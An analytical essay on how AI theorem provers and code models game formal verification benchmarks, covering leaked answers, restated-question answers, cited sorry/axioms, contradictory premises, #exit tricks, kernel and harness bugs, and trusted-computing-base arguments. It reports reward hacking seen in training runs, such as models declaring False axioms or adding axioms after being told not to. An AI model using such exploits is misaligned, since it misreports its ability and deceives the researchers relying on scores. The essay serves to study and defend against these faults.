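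Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of AlphaEvolve's documentation, also warns that the system may exploit "floating-point edge cases" in an evaluator. It recommends fixed random seeds and a final check on data the system has not seen. Those measures suit programs that must handle many inputs, but they would not have exposed the polygon, a single object that fails the same condition every time.

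Circle packing shows that numerical slack can also be harmless. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists a previous record of 2.634, AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276 and a later value of 2.635983283 from the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's check allowed no overlap, but *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports using a script that allowed a slack of 0.000001. *ThetaEvolve* gives ShinkaEvolve's slack as 0.0000001, so the published accounts differ on the constant.

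The tolerance does not explain ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve. Enlarging all 26 radii by half of 0.000001 would add 0.000013 to the sum, about a ninth of the lead. ShinkaEvolve's developers also found that reducing each radius by 0.00000001 removed every violation, and a separate run with AlphaEvolve's strict check reached 2.63597771, which still beats AlphaEvolve's result. Shrinking the circles works because their conditions are inequalities, whereas the polygon's distances must be equal, which leaves no such margin.

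Even with a tolerance of zero, the check is not quite exact, because a computer rounds each distance before comparing it. Leaving a small gap between the circles guards against this but lowers the score. The program in *EvoDuet* (2026), another system for scientific discovery, shrinks the radii until every condition holds strictly. A comment in its code mentions an earlier reduction of 0.05%, which would have lowered the score by about 0.0013, ten times ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve. With a much smaller margin, the program reached 2.635983085. That is below ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283, but shrinking ShinkaEvolve's radii enough to remove the overlaps lowers its total to about 2.635983023, which is below EvoDuet's.

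## Answers and assumptions written into the problem statement

Many formal problem statements already contain the right answer, so a prover only has to confirm an answer that human competitors had to find. If the benchmark's developers leave the answer blank instead, a solver can fill the blank with a restatement of the question and prove that the restatement is correct.

### Questions that are not theorems

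A problem such as "find the smallest n" has no claim to prove until someone supplies the answer. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, a benchmark built from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, estimate that roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Earlier benchmarks such as miniF2F write the answer into the problem statement, so "find the smallest n" becomes "prove that the smallest n is 245".

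Problem B3 of the 2025 competition concerns a nonempty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S too. Must S contain every positive integer? The answer is yes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a Lean version of the problem, which has the following form if P stands for the claim that every such S contains all the positive integers:

```lean
theorem putnam_2025_b3 : ((True) : Prop) ↔ P := by sorry
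```

The sign `↔` means "if and only if", and `True` is a proposition that always holds, so the whole statement is equivalent to P. If the answer had been no, the statement would have `False` in the same place. The first line therefore shows any prover whether to prove P or its negation.

Knowing that the answer is `True` still leaves most of the proof to be done. One proof rewrites 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ as 15ⁿ(135ⁿ − 1) and shows by induction that each number m is in S. It factors m into a product of threes and fives, which divides 15ⁿ for large enough n, and a remaining part, which divides 135ⁿ − 1 for suitable n by Euler's theorem. It then finds an n below m that works for both parts. A prover that wasn't given the answer could try to prove P and its negation in parallel, using about twice the compute.

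An answer written into the problem statement can help a prover more when it is a formula. Putnam 1990 A1 defines the sequence 2, 3, 6, 14, 40, 152, … by a recurrence and asks for a formula that is the sum of two well-known sequences. The solution is n! + 2ⁿ, and the Lean file that *LongCat-Flash-Prover* received already contained both sequences in a definition above the theorem. The model's written reasoning starts from the formula, checks it against the first six terms and then proves it by induction.

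In other problems the answer gives away little because a computer can find it by brute force. In the forum thread *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) posted an AI-written proof of Putnam 1990 A6, which asks how many pairs of subsets of the numbers 1 to 10 meet a certain size condition. The Lean statement includes the answer, 17,711, and the proof is a single call to `native_decide`, which has to go through about a million pairs. A program that can confirm this count could also have produced it. Patel objected to the brute force, which human contestants cannot use.

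Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, measured finding the answer and proving it separately. Of the 346 PutnamBench problems they identified as needing an answer, GPT-5.4 answered 303 correctly when it could run programs to explore small cases. The full system, which then passes the answer to a specialised prover, completed 17. On 75 competition problems from 2026, too recent to be in either model's training data, the figures were 68 and 18.

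Tsoukalas and colleagues warned that finding the answer can be most of a problem's difficulty. For the models that Sun and colleagues tested, finding the answer was much easier than proving it. Some of the older Putnam answers may have been in the training data, but that cannot explain the results for 2026. A stronger prover would narrow the gap, so the result describes these models rather than the problems in general.

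The two kinds of score still measure different things. Sun and colleagues counted 33 evaluations on PutnamBench's Lean leaderboard in which the prover received the answers, and two in which it had to find them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. For a problem like B3, "solved" could mean that the system determined that the claim was true and proved it, or that it proved a claim it was given as true.

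### A blank that accepts the question

PutnamBench's developers designed it to support both tasks. They put the answer in a separate definition outside the theorem, and the theorem refers to it by name. A prover can use the correct definition that the developers supply, or it can start from an empty one and fill it in. The second option is closer to the original competition, but Lean will accept anything of the right type in the blank. For a yes-or-no question like B3 the type is `Prop`, the type of all propositions, and P itself is a proposition:

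```lean
abbrev answer : Prop := P
theorem b3 : answer ↔ P := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that P is equivalent to P, which Lean's standard `Iff.rfl` proves for any proposition. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but it would accept the same two lines if P were false, so the proof gives no information about the set S.

Problems that ask for every object of some kind have the same weakness. Putnam 2008 B5 asks for all continuously differentiable functions f such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The correct answer is the functions x + n and −x + n, where n is an integer. A solver could instead define the answer as the set of all functions with the required property, then prove that a function has the property exactly when it belongs to that set.

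For the 1990 sequence, a solver could define the first of the two "well-known" sequences by the recurrence in the question and the second as zero everywhere, and their sum would be correct. The English text rules this out only by requiring the sequences to be "well-known", a concept that Lean does not have.

Sun and colleagues describe the general pattern. An ordinary theorem has the form

∀X. P(X) → Q(X)

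which means that every X satisfying the assumptions P also satisfies the conclusion Q. A problem that asks for an answer has the form

∃Ψ. ∀X. P(X) → Q(X, Ψ(X))

where Ψ is the answer, and may depend on X. If the problem asks for all solutions, Ψ(X) is a set, and the solver must show that Y belongs to it exactly when Q(X, Y) holds. The solver can always define Ψ(X) as the set of Y for which Q(X, Y) holds, which turns the two sides into the same expression.

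When the answer is a single number, restating the question takes slightly more work. Sun and colleagues use a problem from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In triangle ABC, AB = BC, and I is the centre of the inscribed circle. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 to 6, and all side lengths of both triangles are whole numbers. The problem asks for the smallest possible length of AB, which is 245.

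Lean accepts a proof that gives 245, but it also accepts one that gives `sInf Property`, Lean's expression for the smallest number with the required property. The second proof still has to show that at least one suitable triangle exists, because an empty set has no smallest member. Any suitable triangle will do, such as the one with sides 490, 490 and 20. The solver therefore avoids the main argument, which shows that all suitable triangles are whole-number multiples of the one with sides 245, 245 and 10.

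A solver may not even need to write an expression in the blank. If the Lean statement only claims that a smallest value exists, the solver can prove it with one suitable triangle and the theorem that every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least member. A separate definition, as in PutnamBench, at least requires the solver to write an answer down.

Language models often restate the question when they can. Sun and colleagues gave two models the problems with the answers left blank. They counted how many proofs Lean accepted and how many of those also gave an answer in the form the problem called for.

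| System | 75 problems from 2026: accepted by Lean | With a proper answer | 346 PutnamBench problems: accepted by Lean | With a proper answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32 | 13 | 142 | 8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 25 | 7 | 106 | 7 |
| Sun and colleagues' system | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

On PutnamBench, 94% of GPT-5.4's apparent successes gave an improper answer. The paper's own system had none because it checks the form of each answer before it attempts a proof. An answer counts as improper if it uses any term outside a permitted list, so the category may include some legitimate answers in an unexpected form as well as restatements of the problem.

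### Who decides whether an answer is real

Mathematicians usually recognise a restated question at once, but it is hard to write a rule that does so, and neither the kernel nor a comparison of statements can help. In the forum thread *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) asked how a tool could confirm that a theorem was unchanged if it mentioned a definition that the solver had to fill in. GasStationManager replied that the definition's type stays the same and that the theorem's meaning is supposed to depend on what the solver puts there. For B3, `True` and P both have the type `Prop`, so a type check accepts either.

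PutnamBench states in English the rule that the solver should give a "closed-form" answer. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, also includes some questions that need an answer. According to Sun and colleagues, researchers mostly test provers on versions of both benchmarks with the answers filled in, and there was no formal way to check whether a solver's own answer was acceptable.

Their solution lists the permitted constants for each problem. A constant is any named item in Lean's library, such as addition or the number π. The list for an AIME problem contains only the constant that Lean uses to write numerals. Answers to harder competitions may include elementary arithmetic, and Putnam answers may include university-level functions. The program extracts every constant from the elaborated answer, ignores those that Lean inserts for its own purposes, and rejects the answer if any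 remaining constant is not on the list. It therefore accepts 245 and rejects `sInf Property`.

This rule is strict about form, so it would reject 5 × 49 as an AIME answer even though the value is correct. The researchers generated the lists by simple rules and tested them on the known answers. All 75 answers from 2026 passed, but 45 of the 346 correct Putnam answers failed, and the researchers had to correct those lists by hand.

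A list also limits which terms a solver may use, but not what the solver says with them. If the list allows only numerals, the solver cannot restate the question. But the correct answer to the 2008 problem is a set described by a condition, so its list must allow sets and conditions. A longer list makes it more likely that a solver can restate the question. Sun and colleagues inspected the successful solutions themselves and found no restatements, so the evidence for their method rests partly on human judgement.

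Their count of real solutions has a separate limitation. The system tries several automatic tactics, starting with `native_decide`, before it calls the prover. Without these tactics, it solved 11 of the 2026 problems instead of 18. Some of the difference may therefore depend on trusting Lean's compiler.

A judge with an answer key could instead require a proof that the submitted answer equals the known one. Sun and colleagues describe such a test, which uses the same tactics and provers as their main system. It handles honest answers well, because it would accept 5 × 49 as 245. But `sInf Property` also equals 245, and to prove this the judge would have to solve the original problem. A weak judge would fail and correctly reject the restatement, while a strong one could find the proof and accept the restatement, crediting the solver with work the judge did.

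Neither method carries over easily to research. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects open problems in Lean. Open problems have no answer key, so nobody can insert the answer in advance, compare a submission with it, or test whether a list of permitted constants would allow it. A mathematician who understands the question has to decide whether the submitted answer settles it. For example, a proof that one set of numbers equals another might be a major discovery or only a change of notation.

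### Assumptions that a solver can cite

A problem file can also give away the result by assuming it. Benchmark authors usually write `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean then adds the unproved theorem to its environment, where later code can use it like any other theorem:

```lean
theorem goal : P := by sorry
theorem submission : P := goal
```

The second theorem contains no `sorry` of its own, so a harness that only searches the submitted text for the word will miss the gap. `#print axioms` still reveals it. In the thread Rute opened, Carneiro said he disliked writing statements with `sorry` because it makes citing them "a bit too easy".

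If the author writes `axiom goal : P` instead, a solver can cite the axiom in the same way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 199 uses of such assumptions, all in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. These make up half of the 398 defects that the researchers call mechanically certified. But the checker looks for `axiom` or `sorry` in proofs, and an axiom makes a problem trivial only if it states the goal, easily implies it or contradicts something else. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the 325 problems a solver could have passed this way.

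Rejecting every axiom except Lean's three standard ones prevents a solver from citing any others, but it also rejects honest proofs of problems that need an additional axiom. Rute noted in May 2025 that some CombiBench problems used axioms, and he considered such uses legitimate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had no axiom findings in the copy they checked, so the axioms may have been removed by then, or the checker may not count them. A harness that permits a benchmark's own axioms also permits a proof that only cites one of them.

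Sometimes a proof is meant to rely on statements given without proof. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* breaks a hard theorem into lemmas. Once a lemma is proved, the software shows it to the model as an axiom, without its proof, to save space. The model is allowed to use these axioms but instructed not to add new ones. This is sound as long as the software keeps the proofs and puts them back at the end. Rute wanted a checker for a similar arrangement, in which people prove a theorem using a project's existing unproved lemmas. The checker would have to accept those lemmas but reject any new unproved ones.

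Solvers can also add their own assumptions. One of the nine cheating patterns in the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* was to declare an axiom stating `False` and derive B3 from it. Another was to use Lean's `variable` command to add a contradictory premise to the theorem. Patel found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally introduced axioms even after being told not to. In Patel's tests, 39 of the 45 Sonnet 4.5 solutions that compiled passed SafeVerify, as did 203 of the 234 from Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the failures came from `native_decide`, so new axioms explain only a small share of them.

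Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend replacing `sorry` in benchmark files with `proof_wanted`. This command makes Lean check that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment, so a solver has no theorem called `goal` to cite. They also recommend encoding problems as definitions of propositions, never as axioms.

The `proof_wanted` remedy works against citation, but the researchers are wrong that it also prevents the use of `native_decide`. They reason that Lean never constructs a proof, which is true only of the unsolved problem file. To submit a proof, a solver must replace `proof_wanted` with an ordinary theorem, and can then use any tactic that the harness allows.

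`proof_wanted` also works poorly with SafeVerify and `comparator`. A trusted file that used it would contain no theorem to compare with the submission, so the harness would have to convert the statements first. The `sorry` in the trusted file does little harm, because both tools reject `sorryAx` in the submission.

Carneiro suggested a third arrangement, which resembles the researchers' advice on definitions. The problem's author defines a proposition, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, without claiming that it is true, and the solver proves a theorem whose statement is that proposition. The solver can't cite the proposition as an established result, and a tool can still compare the theorem with it. Rute objected that developers don't usually train provers on theorems in this form, and that the form becomes awkward when the solver must also fill in a definition. Carneiro agreed that it was "not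 great" for such cases.

### Fixes in bug reports and specifications that run

Code benchmarks can also disclose solutions. SWE-bench tests whether AI models can repair real software by giving them a project's code and a bug report, then running the project's tests on the changes they write. People who report bugs sometimes suggest a fix. If the report contains the correct code, a model can copy it and pass the tests without finding the cause of the bug.

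The project gets a working repair in either case, and a programmer who used the suggestion would be doing the job well. But readers may take the score as a measure of how well a model finds and repairs faults, and here, as with B3, the task description contains part of the solution.

In formal verification, the specification can itself be a program. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list and to prove it correct, and the specification says that the function must give the same result as a reference function called `refSort`. If Lean can run `refSort`, the shortest solution is to copy it:

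```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := refSort xs
theorem correct (xs : List Nat) : mySort xs = refSort xs := rfl
```

`rfl` proves that two expressions are equal when they reduce to the same thing. The problem statement could instead require the output to be in order and contain the same elements as the input. This describes a sorted list without giving a method for producing one, so the solver has to write an algorithm.

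The kernel accepts `mySort` for the same reason it accepts P ↔ P. Unlike a restated question, which is useless as an answer, the copied program is still useful to someone who needs to sort a list.

An example from Rute's thread lies between the two. The task is to write a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. Rute pointed out that a solver can use Lean's `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a given property, given a proof that one exists. This is close to using `sInf` for the triangle, but `Nat.find` can run. It tries numbers in order until one works, which is a reasonable way to find small primes. GasStationManager replied that such a program may be slow, and that a benchmark must check speed separately if speed matters.

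Voss had described a worse solution to the same task. A student proves by contradiction that a suitable function exists, then uses Lean's `partial` keyword to define a function of the required type that runs forever. The type guarantees that any result would be a prime greater than n, but the specification does not require the function to return a result. GasStationManager bans `partial` and several other keywords in submissions for this reason.

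### True theorems and missing proofs

These cases differ in what they establish, as well as in where the fault is.

| Case | Location | Role | Repair | What the accepted work establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `True` in the statement of B3 | The theorem statement | Sets what counts, and also discloses the answer | The benchmark's authors leave a blank, or whoever reports the score says that the prover had the answer | The whole claim |
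| A blank filled with the question | The blank, which accepts anything of the right type | No component decides whether the answer is real | The people who run the benchmark add a judge | That the claim is equivalent to itself |
| A cited `sorry` or axiom | The problem file, or a harness that permits its axioms | Supplies an assumption that the proof should not have | The authors remove the assumption, or the harness rejects it | Nothing about the claim |
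| A fix in a bug report | The bug report | None of the three roles | The authors edit the report or drop the task | That the repair passes the tests |
| A copied specification | The specification | Sets what counts, and is also a solution | The authors specify a property instead | That the program matches the specification |

The test of role works badly here because a suggested fix in a bug report neither sets the standard, nor applies it, nor carries material between the two. Deleting the suggestion would leave the standard and the tests unchanged, so the same repairs would pass. It matters only because the solver can read it. The restated answer is a different problem for the test of role, because the fault is a missing judge rather than an existing part that works incorrectly.

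In B3, a proof of the accepted theorem is a valid proof that S contains every positive integer, and a mathematician could rely on it. It is not an exploit, since the prover did exactly what the statement required. The only mistake would be to conclude that the prover could have answered the original question. Similarly, a copied fix or sorting program works, but the score is little evidence of the model's skill.

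A solver that cites an axiom stating the goal has not proved the result. The claim may be true, but the submission gives no reason to believe it. The `#exit` trick from the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* also leaves the result unproved, because Lean never reached the theorem. So does using a kernel bug to get a proof of a false statement accepted.

The restated question shares features with both groups. The theorem P ↔ P is true and its proof is valid, so every correct kernel will accept it. But someone who wanted to know whether P holds has learned nothing, which is as bad for them as a cited axiom. The Putnam count of 17,711 is a borderline case of another kind. The number is correct, but whether the submission proved it depends on whether the reader accepts the compiler's work.

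The difference also matters in reinforcement learning. A prover that earns a reward for B3 with the answer supplied still practices proving theorems, because it had to find the induction. A prover that earns a reward for `Iff.rfl` learns to restate questions, and one that earns a reward for citing an axiom learns to look for axioms. If Sun and colleagues had rewarded GPT-5.4 whenever Lean accepted its submission, it would have earned rewards on 142 PutnamBench problems, 134 of them with an improper answer.

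## Is it all one trusted computing base?

A compiled string function that returns the wrong string, a tolerance of 0.01 and a theorem with a missing hypothesis belong to different layers, or to no single one, but people relied on all three and nothing checked them. One view is therefore that dividing them into layers obscures a single problem, the size of the trusted computing base (TCB). The term comes from computer security, where it had a narrower meaning.

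### From guarding secrets to checking proofs

A 1972 planning study by James P. Anderson for the US Air Force described a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism should be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the research organisation MITRE, used the new term for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system.

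The US Department of Defense (1985) also built its criteria for rating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, around the term "trusted computing base" (TCB). It chose the term because it also covered systems whose trusted part was too large or complex to analyse completely, although such systems could earn only the lower ratings. The department told designers to keep the TCB "as simple as possible" for its functions, and warned that confidence in it becomes harder to justify as the code grows.

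The Orange Book's glossary adds that a TCB's ability to enforce a security policy depends both on its own mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. If an administrator gives someone too high a clearance, even a flawless TCB will let that person read secrets they shouldn't see. The Department of Defense thus treated human input as separate from the TCB.

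*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave without harm. In the system it described, gathering the evidence for a request might involve searching databases and contacting distant servers. A very simple algorithm then checked that the evidence justified access, and only that algorithm and the encryption had to be in the TCB. Lean divides the work similarly, with tactics that search for a proof and a kernel that checks it.

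Lampson and colleagues added that when a part outside the TCB fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted, but it must never grant access it should have refused. By this standard, a faulty tactic that misses a proof is harmless, because it doesn't lead anyone to believe a false theorem. The same is true when `comparator` rejects a valid proof because Lean wrote the same statement in two different ways.

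### The argument in four premises

The case for treating all verification exploits as one problem goes like this:

1. An accepted result is only as reliable as every unchecked part it depends on.
2. The specification, the checker and the harness all contain such parts.
3. A search rewarded for acceptance uses whichever part fails.
4. A part can move from one layer to another without any change in risk.

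There is one list of trusted parts, which the layers only divide up, and the task is to shorten it.

Some of this is true by definition. If the TCB is everything unchecked whose failure could make an accepted result wrong, then it includes the specification. Under the Orange Book's definition, a wrong theorem statement would be closer to a wrong clearance, which is an error in what people told the system. We can't conclude from the first definition alone that shortening the list is the right remedy.

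### A longer list can be safer

The premise about reliability holds for parts that must all work. Suppose a result depends on five parts, each with an independent 1% chance of having an exploitable fault. The chance that none has such a fault is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Each additional part that must work lowers that chance.

Adding a second kernel reduces the risk even though the user runs more code, because both kernels must accept a false proof before it passes. If each has a 1% chance of accepting it and their faults are independent, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. The real gain is smaller because the faults are not fully independent. Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof in August 2026.

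The premise should therefore be that a result's reliability depends on each part that could spoil it alone and on each group of parts that could spoil it by failing together. Shortening this list means removing ways to fail, which sometimes requires adding code.

### What a user still trusts after comparator

Lean's developers consider `comparator` the strictest of their recommended checks. The Lean Language Reference lists five assumptions that remain after a proof passes it. The table assigns each assumption to a layer and adds what might expose a fault in it.

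| Remaining assumption | Layer | What might expose a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic is sound | Checker, as the rules that every kernel implements | Mathematical study of the logic |
| `comparator` passes the material along correctly | Harness, although `comparator` also decides whether two statements match | Code review and deliberate attacks |
| The sandbox is secure | Harness | Security testing |
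| No single bug affects all the kernels in use | Checker | A further kernel, or a proof that one kernel is correct |
| The trusted statement contains no human error and does not mislead its reader | Specification | Someone who knows what the theorem should mean |

All three layers appear in the rows, so even the strictest check leaves unchecked parts in each. The rows don't match the layers neatly, though. `comparator` both carries material and decides, so a fault in how it matches statements would belong to more than one layer.

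The list is also incomplete. It leaves out the hardware and the compilers that built the tools, both of which Carneiro included in his list of what Lean users trust. It also omits the axioms that the user permits, although a false one would let a false theorem through. The number of rows does not measure the amount of trust, since the sandbox takes up one row but relies on an operating system far larger than Lean's kernel.

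Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The first four assumptions concern validity and the last concerns meaning. They advise anyone in doubt about the meaning to examine the statement and every definition it refers to, especially custom notation and type classes. Some external checkers can print a statement without the notation its source file introduced. This removes one way of misleading readers, but someone must still read the statement and recognise a mistake.

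### Which fault a search finds first

In the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a model trained against a flawed proof checker will find the flaw "with sufficient exploration", and that developers would face a constant arms race. Rute doubted there would always be bugs to find. He replied that if the community did things right, attackers would face only a small amount of heavily inspected code. He suggested strengthening it further with other type checkers, occasional translation into other logics and a formally verified kernel.

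The kernel bugs of July and August 2026 support GasStationManager's side, since they were in the kind of code Rute had in mind. But Rute had allowed for an "ingenious exploit" of the kernel, and several of these needed the company's strongest models or people who knew Lean well. The model in the *LongCat-Flash-Prover* training run learned to write `#exit` above a theorem, which is much easier. When an easy trick earns the full reward, there is little incentive to search for a harder one.

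A search tends to exploit the faulty part that is easiest to find, then moves to the next easiest when developers repair it. It also matters how many problems an exploit works on. A contradictory assumption in one problem statement earns a reward only on that problem, whereas a fault in the kernel or the harness may earn one on every problem. Training is therefore likely to reinforce reusable exploits more strongly, even if errors in problem statements are more common.

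GasStationManager also pointed out that a model could break the checker during training without anyone learning of it. He proposed adding theorems known to be false to the training set as canaries. If the software accepts a proof of one, something is wrong. Another version is to add a theorem together with its negation and look for cases where the model "proves" both. Rute thought language models might not attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager worried that discarding the models caught by canaries might leave those that had learned to avoid them.

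A canary can reveal a fault in the kernel or the harness without identifying which, but it is much less effective at detecting a bad specification. The assumptions in the CombiBench problem about periodic words contradict each other, so a prover can easily prove the statement. It cannot prove the negation, which would require a word that satisfies those assumptions, so a test that looks for both proofs would find nothing wrong.

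A reader who checks a proof without running Lean could in principle catch a failure in any layer. GasStationManager asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to judge each step of two proofs this way. Both models noticed the `apply?` in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's bogus proof. Both also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they could not follow its long chains of tactics. Two proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, but a judge that rejects everything hard to read would be little use for difficult theorems.

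### Moving trust without removing it

The redesign of `native_decide` in Lean 4.29 is good evidence that a part can change layers and keep the same faults. A user could prove the same false theorem with the faulty string function before and after the redesign.

Tolerance constants give a simpler example. Suppose a benchmark's developers copy the value 0.01 from the test code into the written task and have the test read it from there. The constant has moved from the harness to the specification. Exactly the same programs pass, but people who would never open the test code may now see the number in the task and object that it is too loose for a softmax.

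The `native_decide` redesign likewise made trust in the compiler easier to see, but it made forging an axiom easier. A move between layers can therefore change the total risk without changing a particular fault, because it changes who sees the fault and what else an attacker can do.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same kind of move on a larger scale. Someone verifying a C program must decide whether the proof should also describe the compiler and the chip. Including them makes the proof cover more of what happens when the program runs, but its statement becomes far longer and may be as hard to review as the code. The description of the chip may also be wrong. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, an effect that an ordinary description of memory rules out.

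Verifying more of the system can move trust from the environment to the specification. Whether the user gains depends on which of the two is easier to get right.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The best evidence on where trusted parts fail comes from outside mathematics. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The developers of each system had produced machine-checked proofs about how the servers behave.

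The researchers read the code and documentation, and wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs, and the developers had fixed or confirmed nearly all of them by publication.

| Part | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once |
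| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one |
| The distributed protocols themselves | 0 | None |

The paper's discussion speaks of four bugs in verification tools, but its own list contains three.

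IronFleet did carry out each request only once. To show that the proof did not depend on this, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not count it as a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code. The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program, which asserted a condition it had just checked, so the assertion was always true.

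The error in IronFleet's build tool resembles the harness failure in the *LongCat-Flash-Prover* training run. The tool read the verifier's first message, which listed no errors, and stopped before the message reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the developers had mistakenly packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. The tool then approved even a program that asserted "false". Neither this bug nor the other serious bug in the verification tools was in the code that reasons about proofs.

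The study supports the one-list view in one important respect, because the shim had 11 of the 16 bugs and fits none of the three layers well. It runs in the finished product, after verification, so it is not part of the harness that carried the program to the checker. Most of its bugs arose because the proofs assumed something about networks or disks that the shim did not provide. The usual repair is to change the shim, though one could call the mismatch an error in the specification. A reviewer who examined only the specification, the checker and the harness could miss most of the 16 bugs, and would be less likely to miss them by listing everything the proof relied on.

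The study's proposed remedies support keeping the parts separate. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the shim or verifying more of it, proving properties of specifications, and designing verification tools to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. They conclude that no single testing technique would be enough. Their toolkit combines several and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study also counts against shortening the list of trusted components without regard to where the faults are. The interface parts that contained the bugs were usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the TCB. A much smaller operating system would have left almost all of the bugs in place. However, the researchers did not search the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their results cannot show that those parts were sound.

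They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs suggests that verification worked well on the code it covered.

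Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Verified code can violate a proved property only if the developers make a mistake in the program and another in the specification or verifier that hides it. Honest developers would produce such a pair only by coincidence. A prover trained to get its submissions accepted can search for one whose error the checker's fault hides, so the user can no longer rely on such pairs being unlikely. A second kernel still helps, because the prover controls neither kernel.

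### Why one remedy does not fit every part

Developers can make a kernel safer by removing unnecessary features, because that code might accept a false proof, but shortening a specification by removing a condition may create a fault. The CombiBench problem about periodic words became exploitable because its Lean version lacked the restriction to positive numbers, and IronFleet's specification was weak because it lacked a requirement. A specification needs to be easy to review, and errors are not always easiest to see in the shortest version.

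A computer also cannot settle whether a specification is right. A second kernel can check the first, and a proof can show that a kernel follows the rules of its logic. A specification can be compared with another formal statement, but someone had to write that one too, so at some point a person has to compare the formal text with what they want. The post on LessWrong gives the example of a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's meaning. If the proof assumes that the program always finishes, it may be valid but almost useless.

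Proofs can still help with that comparison. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single increment could leave the counter in any state. This result was obviously wrong, which exposed the missing requirement. But a person still had to recognise that it was wrong, and the researchers acknowledged that the correctness of the topmost specification would remain an open question.

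A defender of the one-list view can accept all this, since Lean's developers do include the theorem statement among their remaining assumptions. But the defender must then give up the idea that a single remedy works for every entry on the list.

A list of the parts in the TCB also doesn't show which one deserves attention first. Faulty hardware and a careless test script could both make a wrong result pass, but a model in training is much more likely to exploit the script. To rank the parts, developers need to estimate how likely each is to contain a usable fault, how hard the fault would be to find, how many results it would affect and whether anyone would notice. Some of these estimates depend on the user's setup. For example, one of the July kernel bugs endangered users of `comparator`, but the other did not.

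When a problem statement in a benchmark leaks the answer, the score can overstate the prover's ability even if every trusted part is sound. One good reply is that "this theorem is true" and "this system could have answered the question" are separate claims, and that the second relies on the problem statement not giving the answer away. But each claim then needs its own list of what must be trusted. The Orange Book could refer to one TCB because each system had a unified security policy to enforce, whereas a benchmark score usually has to support both claims.

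### A bet that treats two failures alike

In September 2026 two programmers, Max and Thomas, made a bet on LessWrong, mentioned earlier, about whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass `comparator` and take experts at least 48 hours to expose. Max works in formal methods and computer security. Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms, code that extends Lean itself, for the Mathlib Initiative. Max wins if such a proof appears within a year, and the $256 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. The bet deliberately ignores the layers, so the flaw can be either a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of a bug in Lean.

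Which of the two had happened would make little difference to a mathematician who believed the theorem during those two days. To that extent, the terms fit the one-list view. But the difference matters for predicting the result, for the reasons given on each side.

Max expects AI companies to do more reinforcement learning on theorem proving because its results are easy to check automatically. He also expects the models to cheat. He is unsure whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some when a model exploited its reward. Thomas agrees that Lean has more soundness bugs and that models will exploit some of them, but he doubts that a proof relying on such a bug would fool the Lean community for two days.

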